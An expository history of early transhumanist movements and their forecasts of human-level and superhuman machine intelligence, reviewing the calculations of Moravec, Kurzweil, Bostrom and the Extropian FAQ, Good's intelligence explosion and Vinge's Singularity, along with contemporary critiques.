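# Early Transhumanist Forecasts of Machine Intelligence and Their Rank Beside Cryonics and Nanotechnology

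## Who the early transhumanists were and what they hoped for

Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The movement's early period runs from the 1960s, when a few Americans began to freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, to about 2005. In that period, writers in and around the movement predicted that machines would match human intelligence within decades and then far exceed it. They also expected an end to ageing, factories that build with single atoms, and the copying of human minds into computers.

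"Early transhumanist writer" mostly means someone who belonged to one of a handful of small groups or wrote for their magazines and mailing lists. The category has no sharp boundary, because some of the forecasts that shaped the movement came from people who had little to do with these groups.

### The groups, from 1962 to 1998

Cryonics, the preservation of legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope that later technology can revive them, came first. Its founder, Robert Ettinger, taught physics and mathematics at colleges in Michigan. German mortar fire had badly wounded him in December 1944, and The Independent traces his optimism about future medicine to the bone-graft surgery that saved his legs. According to Transhumanism Wiki's *Robert Ettinger*, he privately published a preliminary version of his book *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1962, and Doubleday published the hardcover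 in 1964.

Lepore (2010) reports in *The Iceman* that the first cryonic freezing, in 1966, ended with a burial a few months later. In January 1967, a group in California froze James Bedford, a retired psychology professor. Cryonics never became large. When Lepore visited Ettinger's Cryonics Institute, it had a little over 800 members and held fewer than a hundred bodies, including those of Ettinger's mother and two wives. Lepore adds that laboratory scientists generally do not expect the dead to be revived.

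F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American novelist who taught at the New School in New York, supplied much of the early vocabulary. The biologist Julian Huxley had written of "transhumanism" in 1957, but Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, repeats an account that dates the first use of "transhuman" to Esfandiary's teaching in 1966. Esfandiary used the word for a person in transition, whose technology, habits and outlook were already moving beyond the human. In the 1970s he wrote a trilogy of popular books, and Bidoun's *The Future Takes Forever* quotes the slogan of the best known, *Up-Wingers* (1973): "Neither Right nor Left — I am Up." He later changed his name to FM-2030 to show his confidence in the future. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described his *Are You a Transhuman?* as offering readers 25 self-tests of their readiness for rapid change. He died in July 2000, and Vita-More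 (2000), in *FM-2030 Undergoing Cryonic Suspension*, told the movement's members that he was being frozen.

In the 1980s, a circle of engineers around Eric Drexler joined the early transhumanists. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) argued for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines that could also copy themselves would place atoms precisely. Drexler called a general-purpose machine of this kind an assembler and, according to MIT Technology Review, expected it within a few decades. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to prepare for it.

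Foresight held its first conference in October 1989, ten days after an earthquake forced it to find a new venue. Foresight Institute's *1989* gives the attendance as 150 invited researchers from universities and companies such as IBM and DuPont. Besides chemistry, the programme covered radical life extension, in a talk by Greg Fahy of the American Red Cross, and ways to keep self-copying machines under control, in a talk by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. Merkle later wrote about uploading for the Extropians, and Drexler promoted cryonics, so the nanotechnology, Extropian and cryonics circles overlapped a good deal.

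The Extropians brought these interests together. Their founder grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. He studied at Oxford, where he became the first person in Europe to sign up for freezing with the American firm Alcor, and then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. There he renamed himself Max More. He and Tom W. Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, puts the first print run at 50 copies. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, meaning growth in intelligence, order, vitality and so on.

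A mailing list followed in 1991. The founding date of the Extropy Institute is less certain, since Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* gives 1990 and Hughes gives 1992. The magazine's issue dates suggest 1992, because Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* lists the notice of the Institute's launch in issue 9, and Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* dates issue 10 to 1993. The Institute held its Extro conferences in 1994, 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001.

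The Institute was small, and its office was an upstairs room in More's apartment. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the *Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the mailing list. Goertzel puts the magazine's subscribers at several thousand before it moved to the Web in 1997. Hughes describes the list's typical subscriber as a young, well-educated American man with radical libertarian politics. Libertarianism mattered to the founders almost as much as the technology did, and it put off a number of sympathisers, especially in Europe.

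The World Transhumanist Association gave those sympathisers an organisation of their own. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at the London School of Economics, led the project with the British philosopher David Pearce. Bostrom wanted to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline", with a journal and open discussion of risks as well as benefits. Dozens of people, including More, helped to draft the association's founding documents. Hughes dates its founding to 1997, but Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998), sent out on 2 February 1998, gives the year as 1998. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members.

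### Uploading, superintelligence and the Singularity

Uploading means copying the structure of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, the Extropians' own answers to common questions, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues argue that memory and identity lie in the connections between nerve cells. They reason that a sufficiently fine scan could record those connections, and a computer could then model each cell. If the model can also change itself as a brain does when it learns, it should behave as the same person.

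They also describe a gradual route, in which tiny computers replace the brain's cells one by one and the person never loses consciousness. The expected benefits were speed as well as survival, since a mind on such hardware might think hundreds or thousands of times faster than a brain. Earlier writers had called the process "downloading". The Extropians changed the word to "uploading" because they supposed nobody would want to move into a machine with less capacity than their own brain.

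Superintelligence is a different hope because it does not have to be copied from a human mind. *What Is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as artificial intelligence that does better than the most gifted people in nearly every field, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. This is a much higher bar than human-level machine intelligence, which only has to do intellectual work about as well as a person. The distinction matters because forecasters often gave one date for human-level intelligence and a later one for superintelligence.

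"Singularity" is a more confusing term because the Extropians used it in two senses, both of which Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey explain in the FAQ. They themselves use it to mean the period when technical progress is fastest. New technology supports more people, who have more ideas, so progress speeds up until it nears physical limits such as the speed of light and must slow down. The rate of progress therefore peaks only once, somewhere in between.

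The other sense comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge. Eder and McCluskey describe Vinge's Singularity as a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future, and they add that such a horizon should recede as people approach it. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) ties the idea to a specific cause, the use of technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence.

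A Singularity in the sense of peak progress does not require a thinking machine, and the FAQ mentions people who expected nanotechnology to bring it about. Hughes, describing the Extropians of 2002, likewise calls their Singularity a rupture in social life brought on by genetic, computing and molecular technologies together. So a member who said the Singularity was near was not necessarily singling out artificial intelligence as the technology to watch.

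### How Good, Vinge and Moravec stood to the movement

Three of the forecasters who most influenced the movement had different relationships to it. I. J. Good, a British statistician, described the intelligence explosion (machines designing better machines, which then design even better ones) in 1965, more than twenty years before the first issue of *Extropy*. He is best thought of as a precursor whose argument transhumanists later took up.

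Vinge was a contemporary of the early transhumanists but was outside their movement. He gave his 1993 essay at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre and published it in the *Whole Earth Review*. The FAQ nonetheless credits his novel *Marooned in Realtime* with popularising the Singularity. In the novel, people who have slept through the decisive years wake to find the rest of humanity gone.

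Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was much closer to the Extropians. Max More reviewed his book *Mind Children* in the second issue of *Extropy*, and Moravec later wrote two articles for the magazine. He also gave the keynote at the first Extro conference, on how robots would supersede humans. Hughes calls him a member of the Extropian board, and Goertzel calls him a "stalwart and hero" of the movement. His career and forecasts did not depend on the Extropians, but it would be odd to call him an outsider.

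### Machine intelligence as one item on a list

The Extropians usually explained their interests with a list that included artificial intelligence. Eric Watt Forste, answering the FAQ's question "What is an extropian?", names technologies that seem a little weird to outsiders: space development, cryonics, life extension, memetics (the study of how ideas spread and compete), artificial intelligence and "smart drugs". More's 1990 definition of transhumanism, which Hughes reprints, has a similar list that includes neuroscience, drugs that act on the brain, life extension, nanotechnology, "artificial ultraintelligence" (an echo of Good's term) and living in space.

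Seven years later More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, described the magazine's subjects for prospective members. The description begins with treatments against ageing and puts "machine intelligence and artificial life" second from last, some way after advice on how to abolish income tax. The order should not count for too much, because More was selling memberships and readers could buy vitamins but not a superintelligence. Still, if More had thought that machine intelligence would decide everything else, he probably would not have listed it so late.

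The FAQ's ten recommended books cover an equally wide range of subjects. Three deal with free-market economics and politics: Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource*, David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* and Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* covers evolution, Paul Churchland's *Matter and Consciousness* the philosophy of mind, and Drexler's *Engines of Creation* nanotechnology. Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* is a humorous account of the fringe groups from which the movement grew. The list also includes Robert Anton Wilson's *Prometheus Rising* and a work of fiction, Marc Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*. Only Moravec's *Mind Children* is mainly about intelligent machines.

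*Extropy* ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. The titles Reboil lists for issues 2 to 17 cover a wide mix of subjects, but none contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". The 1993 issue included Moravec's essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" and pieces by Hal Finney on electronic cash, by More on self-transformation and by J. Storrs Hall on molecular computers. Other issues covered private law, wormholes, ocean colonies, melatonin and the case against monogamy. Hall, whom Reboil credits with six pieces, wrote mostly about nanotechnology.

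The magazine gave somewhat more attention to learning machines than that last fact suggests. Simon D. Levy wrote a seven-part technical series on "neurocomputing", which covered perceptrons (an early kind of artificial neural network), genetic algorithms and related methods. The conferences also gave machine intelligence a prominent place. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field, was the keynote speaker in 1995, following Moravec in 1994. The mailing list might show even more interest in the subject, but it was private in its early years. More (1996), in a reply about the list's history, confirmed that this policy had only just changed, and the subscriber he was answering considered the older discussions essentially lost.

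Members' activities and conversations fit the printed lists better than the keynotes. McClellan's long portrait of the Los Angeles group covers uploading, molecule-sized robots that clean arteries, a floating free state and a good deal of cryonics, with no mention of artificial intelligence. One member, a film prop maker, had come to the group through cryonics after a car crash, and McClellan says many others had also come through cryonics. Romana Machado, who worked on software at Apple, listed five things a person could do immediately to fight entropy: care for the mind, care for the body, plan finances, learn self-defence and get a cryonics contract.

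Nanotechnology was perhaps the one technology that connected the others on the list. In the FAQ, atomically precise machines provide faster computers, tools for scanning a brain, the repair of ageing cells and the revival of frozen patients. In his 1998 survey, Bostrom likewise thought that reviving anyone frozen by the methods of the day would require mature nanotechnology, that uploading would probably require it too, and that a cure for ageing might. Superintelligent machines head his list of ten possibilities, ahead of mood-lifting drugs and space colonies, but he did not make the other nine depend on them. In his "Technology Postulate", he claimed only that several of the ten, or equally profound changes, would become feasible within about seventy years.

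By 2000 at least one Extropian, Eliezer Yudkowsky, clearly dissented from this even spread. Goertzel, sorting the leading Extropians by their main interest, listed Moravec under robotics and More under life extension. Yudkowsky, one of the younger members, planned instead to build a computer smarter than people and let it work out the rest.

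## Forecasts from the growth of computer power

The most common way to predict when machine intelligence would arrive was to estimate when computers would be as powerful as brains. *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, has ten entries for 1970 to 2005. All but Ray Solomonoff's, from 1985, rely at least partly on the growth of hardware. These nine include Vinge's 1993 forecast and an early one by Yudkowsky.

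The calculation goes like this. Estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs. Find out how many a fixed sum of money buys today. Assume that this second number will keep doubling at a steady rate. Then:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain power ÷ present power)

The base-2 logarithm of the gap is the number of doublings needed to close it. A thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, and a millionfold gap about twenty.

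### The Extropians' worked example

In the Extropians' FAQ, Hibbert and colleagues assume that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), and that each synapse can fire up to 1,000 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁷ bits a second. A 300 MHz, 64-bit chip of 1998 handled about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits a second. Hiring one engineer cost about as much as 100 complete PCs, which together handled 2 × 10¹² bits a second. The brain's rate was 50,000 times higher than that of the 100 PCs.

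Closing that gap takes 15.6 doublings, or about 16. That would take about 32 years at the FAQ's doubling time of two years.

Counting from 1998, that gives 2030, but the same FAQ answer gives "about the year 2035" as the most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity. Dani Eder, who helped write the answer, had already argued for 2035 in a 1993 posting listed by AI Impacts. Eder used hardware growth and a curve of human population growth that rises to infinity at about that time. The 2035 date is therefore probably older than the FAQ's calculation, which may explain the five-year difference.

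The surviving copy of the FAQ also includes material written after 1998. Robert Munafo, who hosts it, added to several answers and last updated it in January 2011. The answer on the Singularity mentions clock speeds levelling off at about 5 GHz, which happened after 1998. The prices and chips in the worked example fit 1998, so the calculation is probably original.

The FAQ's calculation is meant to date the point at which, it claims, the total brainpower available, human and computer together, will begin to jump. It uses the cost of an engineer because once that amount buys as much raw computing power as an engineer's brain has, brainpower becomes as cheap to buy as to hire. This assumes that somebody knows how to turn the computing power into engineering.

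The estimate of the brain's computing power is the least certain input, but even a large error in it changes the forecast date fairly little. If matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing power than the FAQ assumes, the date moves ten doublings, or about 20 years, later, to 2050. If it takes a thousand times less, the date moves earlier, to about 2010. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same argument when a critic suggested that he had underestimated the brain. In Rothstein, Kurzweil and Weisberg's *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he answered that a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by nine years, a millionfold error by seventeen and a billionfold error by twenty-six.

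Those figures imply that computing power doubles in less than eleven months. At the FAQ's two years per doubling, the same errors would add 20, 40 and 60 years. The whole wait is proportional to the doubling time, so the doubling time should be doubted at least as much as the brain estimate. With the FAQ's gap of 50,000, a doubling time of one year gives a forecast of 2014, and eighteen months gives about 2021.

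### Moravec's estimates, from 1974 to 1999

Hans Moravec made forecasts of this kind for three decades, and his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how his numbers changed. In the early 1970s he was writing programs that let a computer see in depth through cameras, and he found the mainframe hopelessly slow even for that. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. But Moravec compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹² operations a second, a million times what his machine could do.

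In 1974 Hans Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of the new microprocessors and close the millionfold gap between computers and the human brain in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, his 1978 paper, still gives ten years for closing the gap. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected an Apollo programme, and he estimated twenty years if people worked as hard on the problem as the weapons laboratories did on theirs. By the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for artificial intelligence seemed unlikely, and he instead estimated that the necessary computer power would become cheap around 2020 or 2030.

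Between 1974 and the mid-1980s, his forecast date slipped by roughly forty years, while his estimate of the brain's computing power rose only tenfold. A tenfold rise takes three or four doublings of computer power, which explains at most seven years of the delay. The rest came from his declining hope that anyone would pay for the machine.

Moravec's better-known estimates start from the retina. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gave the fullest version, in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which Bostrom announced by email in March 1998. Moravec chose the retina because biologists understand it well and because robot vision programs do a similar job. About ten times a second, the retina sends the brain signals from about a million small patches of the image, each reporting an edge or a movement. A program needs about 100 instructions to make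 one such detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

To scale up from the retina to the whole brain, Moravec used the number of neurons in *Mind Children* (1988) and got 10¹³ operations a second. In the 1998 paper and the book *Robot* (1999), he used volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. By his figures, the brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres are about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 100 million MIPS.

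Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, which is one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he concluded that the match supported the estimate. The support is weak because he had no independent measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. If the estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

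Moravec based his forecast on when a machine with enough computing power would cost about $1,000. Supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s. He wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s if that trend continued. In *Mind Children* he had expected $10 million supercomputers to meet his earlier estimate, which was a tenth as large, before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to meet it by 2030. Raising the estimate did not delay his date because computers had improved faster than he had assumed.

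The forecast date depends heavily on the price chosen. Grace (2015) points out that a computer able to replace a worker paid $50 an hour for three years would be worth around $1 million. On that reasoning, somebody would build the machine when it still cost a thousand times as much as Moravec's, ten doublings earlier.

### The ladder from reptile to human

Moravec thought machine intelligence needed more than computing power, and he had a theory about how the programs would be developed. He observed that computers could already reason about as well as college freshmen, while robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed this difference to evolution, which has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract thought for perhaps less than a hundred thousand. He concluded that the hard part was building everything an animal can do, and that the way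 to do it was to develop these abilities in the order in which animals acquired them.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) forecast four generations of general-purpose robots. The first, due between 2000 and 2010, would have 1,000 MIPS and roughly the abilities of a reptile. It could find its way around a building and handle ordinary objects, but it would follow its programs rigidly. Robots of the 2010s, with 30,000 MIPS, would learn as a mammal does, repeating what had worked and dropping what had failed. In the 2020s, a million MIPS would allow a robot to keep a running simulation of its surroundings. It could rehearse a task, or imitate someone else after watching them do it, as a primate can. The robots of the 2030s would add reasoning and language, and a person could give them instructions as general as "earn a living".

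Each generation of robots would depend on the large computers of the one before. Factory supercomputers would do the learning for the first robots, and ten years later robots would carry that much computing power themselves. The human-class robot has only 3 million MIPS, less than a third of the same article's estimate for a human brain.

Moravec's *Robot* (1999) kept to much the same timetable, predicting human-level machines by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050. His magazine article of that year, *Rise of the Robots*, was a little vaguer. Its heading has robots starting to rival human intelligence by 2050, while the Foresight Institute quotes him as expecting a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. Kirkus Reviews quotes the opening of *Mind Children* as saying that such robots would be common "within fifty years", meaning by 2038. Moravec thus left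 ten years or more between affordable brain-equivalent hardware and a robot that could use it, although in an aside in 1998 he also spoke of working towards "AI around 2020".

### Kurzweil's two forecasts

Kurzweil, who had built reading machines and speech recognisers, made little use of computing power in his first forecast. It concerned the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he predicted that there would be no single day on which a computer passed. Disputed reports of a computer passing would start in the first decade of the twenty-first century, based on short conversations with naive judges. Sometime between 2020 and 2070, every reasonable person familiar with the field would accept that a computer had passed. He reasoned that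 the full test requires advanced language understanding, a vast store of common sense and very subtle decision-making.

Nine years later, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil gave a calculation. Like the FAQ, he assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, but he allowed each connection only 200 calculations a second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for the brain. In 1997, $2,000 worth of specialised chips for neural networks (programs loosely modelled on connected nerve cells) could do about 2 × 10⁹ such calculations a second. The brain's figure is ten million times higher, and at one doubling a year the chips would reach it after 23 doublings, in 2020. He got 2025 for an ordinary personal computer and about 2010 for a supercomputer.

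In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil forecast a $1,000 computer with the processing power of a brain for 2020 and mastery of most of the software of intelligence for 2029. In 1990 he had given a fifty-year range, and 2029 is near the early end of it.

### Bostrom's range

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) was more explicit than Moravec or Kurzweil about the uncertainty of the brain estimate, and he used two figures throughout his calculation. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as the lower figure. For the upper, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations a second. (The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and his dates fit the unrounded number.) The upper figure assumes that a computer must simulate every neuron separately, while the lower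 assumes that efficient programs can replace groups of about a thousand neurons at a time.

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If computer power doubled every twelve to eighteen months, the fastest machine would meet his lower requirement between 2004 and 2008 and his upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for such a machine. These dates are earlier than Moravec's mainly because Bostrom considered the best machine in the world, while Moravec considered one that cost $1,000.

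Bostrom also doubted that the hardware trend was a very reliable basis for forecasts. He noted that "Moore's law" began as an observation by Gordon Moore of Intel about how many components fit on a chip, and that the doubling time had varied between one and two years. He preferred to define it as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, and even then he trusted it for only about fifteen years, to 2012. His upper dates of 2015 and 2024 fall after that, so they rest on his broader view that promising chip technologies were coming.

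Moravec was more confident about the trend. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across, engineers had warned that chips were nearing their limits, but progress then sped up. He expected the similar warnings of 1996 to prove wrong too, and he thought new devices that exploit quantum effects and work better as they shrink would replace ordinary transistors.

| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Machine that must match it | Hardware ready | Machine intelligence |
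|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 computer | by 2030 | by 2038 |
| Bostrom, 1997–98 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2024 | a case for superintelligence by 2033 |
| Hibbert and colleagues, 1998 | 10¹⁷ (bits) | PCs for the cost of one engineer | about 2030 | Singularity about 2035 |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | by 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and later, as in Scientific American | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | about 2020 | 2029 |

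The brain estimates in the table differ by a factor of ten thousand, yet the dates in the last column range only from 2029 to 2040. This is partly because the date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, and partly because the forecasters also chose different prices, doubling times and allowances for software, which happened to offset one another. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than five separate measurements would be, particularly as Bostrom took his lower figure from Moravec.

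### The objection that hardware is not software

The formula can be used to predict when the computer will arrive, but not to work out how to program it to think. The forecasters' contemporaries pointed this out at once. Moravec's paper drew a set of published replies, and he answered most of them within days.

The sharpest criticism came from the economist Robin Hanson, then at Berkeley. Moravec had argued that artificial intelligence improves at the pace at which its researchers get faster machines, citing chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, replied that many researchers had long avoided those fields because they seemed limited by processor speed, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by knowledge, meaning how much a program had been told about the world. If those researchers were right, faster machines would do little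 for the problems they had chosen, and Moravec's examples would be a biased sample.

Moravec answered that McCarthy, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their followers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most human cleverness is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and knowledge. He may well be right, but by including knowledge he concedes half of Hanson's point. When Hanson asked directly whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge, Moravec replied only that he thought computer power was the pacing factor under current circumstances.

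Hanson also reasoned that if Moravec were right that progress depends on the computer power each researcher has, a funder should dismiss nearly everyone and give supercomputers to the few who remain. Moravec tested this idea with a small model that assumed 1,000 researchers with 100-MIPS machines, a target of 100 million MIPS, and costs that halve every year. Full artificial intelligence then arrives in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec argued that many discoveries depend on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he did not believe ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time.

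This concession matters because it makes the date depend on the number of experiments people run as well as on their machines. Hanson noted that, under this model, if adding more workers never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap.

Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, objected that the "fifth generation" project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, yet little had come of it. Duch wrote that intelligence required the right structure as well as speed, and that this structure was fairly easy to find for chess, much harder for Go, and harder still for everyday thinking. Moravec replied that a mouse's brain is a thousand times smaller than a person's, and that nobody expects better organisation to give a mouse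 human intelligence. He argued that the computers used in artificial intelligence had been too weak by a factor of a hundred million.

Forecasts based on hardware can understate how much programming remains, as a comment by the systems architect Dan Clemmensen shows. Clemmensen, who meant to be encouraging, guessed that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power on problems other than chess. If so, the hardware for human-level intelligence already existed in 1998, and what remained was "merely" a small matter of programming.

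Some commentators accepted Moravec's approach but disputed his number. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, thought the retina might be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, since it is flat, highly optimised and rather uniform. He added that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. However, a smaller ratio would lower the estimate. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex, was 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times higher than Moravec's. If it is right, the forecast date would be six or seven doublings of computer power later.

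### Three answers from the forecasters

One answer was that cheap computing lets machines learn what programmers cannot write down. Moravec's best example was software that reads printed text. At the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, such programs used hand-built descriptions of letter shapes. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and later ones learned everything from examples. Speech recognition had also shifted to learning from examples. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that had learned to recognise words from hundreds of hours of volunteers' recordings. This answer addresses Duch's objection better than the mouse example does, because it describes how structure might come from computing. It is a weaker reply to Hanson, since reading and speech are again fields in which processor speed was the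 obvious bottleneck.

Another answer was to copy the brain. Bostrom thought this would require only the brain's general principles, not a map of any particular person's brain. A program would need the brain's learning rules, of which there might be only two or three, a suitable starting structure, and a stream of input from cameras and microphones. Bostrom cited experiments on the flexibility of the cortex as evidence that the starting structure would not be hopelessly complicated. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets, the area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one area of cortex can take on another's function, the genes probably do not specify each area in detail.

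He guessed that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012, but fairly called this "a wild guess", since he had no doubling curve for neuroscience. He also dismissed backpropagation, the training method behind today's large models, saying it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Kurzweil, who was bolder, proposed scanning a frozen brain slice by slice or sending microscopic robots through the capillaries of a living one, and he held that scanning was improving exponentially, as computers were. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he remarked that far fewer people now doubted the hardware and that the remaining doubt was about software. He again answered that doubt by pointing to the project of reverse-engineering the brain.

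Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, argued that artificial intelligence had so far disappointed people because researchers had moved to cheaper machines. The typical machine cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. Computing became cheaper at about the same rate, so for thirty years a typical program ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec rated as barely the power of an insect. The power available to each program began to grow only after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by the middle of the decade and several hundred by 1998. Robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, then began to drive across the country.

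Hanson doubted that every researcher had had so little computing power, and mentioned the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors. Moravec had tried one in 1992, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it for his robot program, while his desktop computer gave 20.

Thirty years of failure on computers running at 1 MIPS are little evidence of what would happen at 100 million MIPS, so they are not a good argument against the forecasts. Bostrom made this point. But the failures do not prove that computing power was the only thing missing, since the lack of theories that McCarthy described would explain them equally well.

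In a postscript to his paper in October 2005, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power within the range of dates Bostrom had given. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence seemed to have occurred. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had meant only to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, which he considered less than 50% likely.

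## Forecasts from machines that design better machines

The growth of computer power can at best suggest when a machine might match a person. Many early transhumanists also expected machines to far surpass people soon afterwards, in some forecasts within days. They based this expectation on the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.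 He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Good had given talks on the idea in October 1962 and January 1963. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he finished a first draft of the paper in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964.

Good's argument relies heavily on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which already designs machines better than anyone alive. A machine that only matches a good engineer does not qualify, so the step from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence needs a separate argument. Even after that step, the improvements might not add up to an explosion. If the second machine were 50% more capable than the first, and each later improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever but never become twice as capable as the first.

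Good thought designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, because faster computers would not be enough. He offered a theory, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, of how groups of nerve cells hold memories and meanings. His predicted date therefore depended on brain science as well as electronics. In *The Singularity*, a much later philosophical study, Chalmers traces the basic argument to Good's paper.

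### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge turned the argument into a dated forecast in 1993. He listed four ways technology might create greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that together they count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the natural human intellect. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since only one has to work.

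The first three routes depend on better computers, and hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Vinge concluded from that trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The abstract of the original version, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, adds that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge reported the complaint and responded by giving dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. This partly answers the complaint, because people can repeat "thirty years from now" indefinitely, whereas 2030 is a fixed deadline. It does not explain why earlier claims had failed. Good's earlier claim, which Vinge quotes at length, had only seven years left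 to come true.

Vinge gives a better answer elsewhere in the essay, where he writes that it is probably foolish to expect anyone to create human-equivalent intelligence until hardware is as powerful as a brain. On that view, the failures of the previous thirty years were to be expected, as Moravec also argued. Vinge thought the software would be tricky too, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

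That last point is hard to reconcile with Vinge's range. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. If the software comes later, 2030 looks early for an outer limit. Vinge may have kept that limit because he did not think artificial intelligence was the easiest route.

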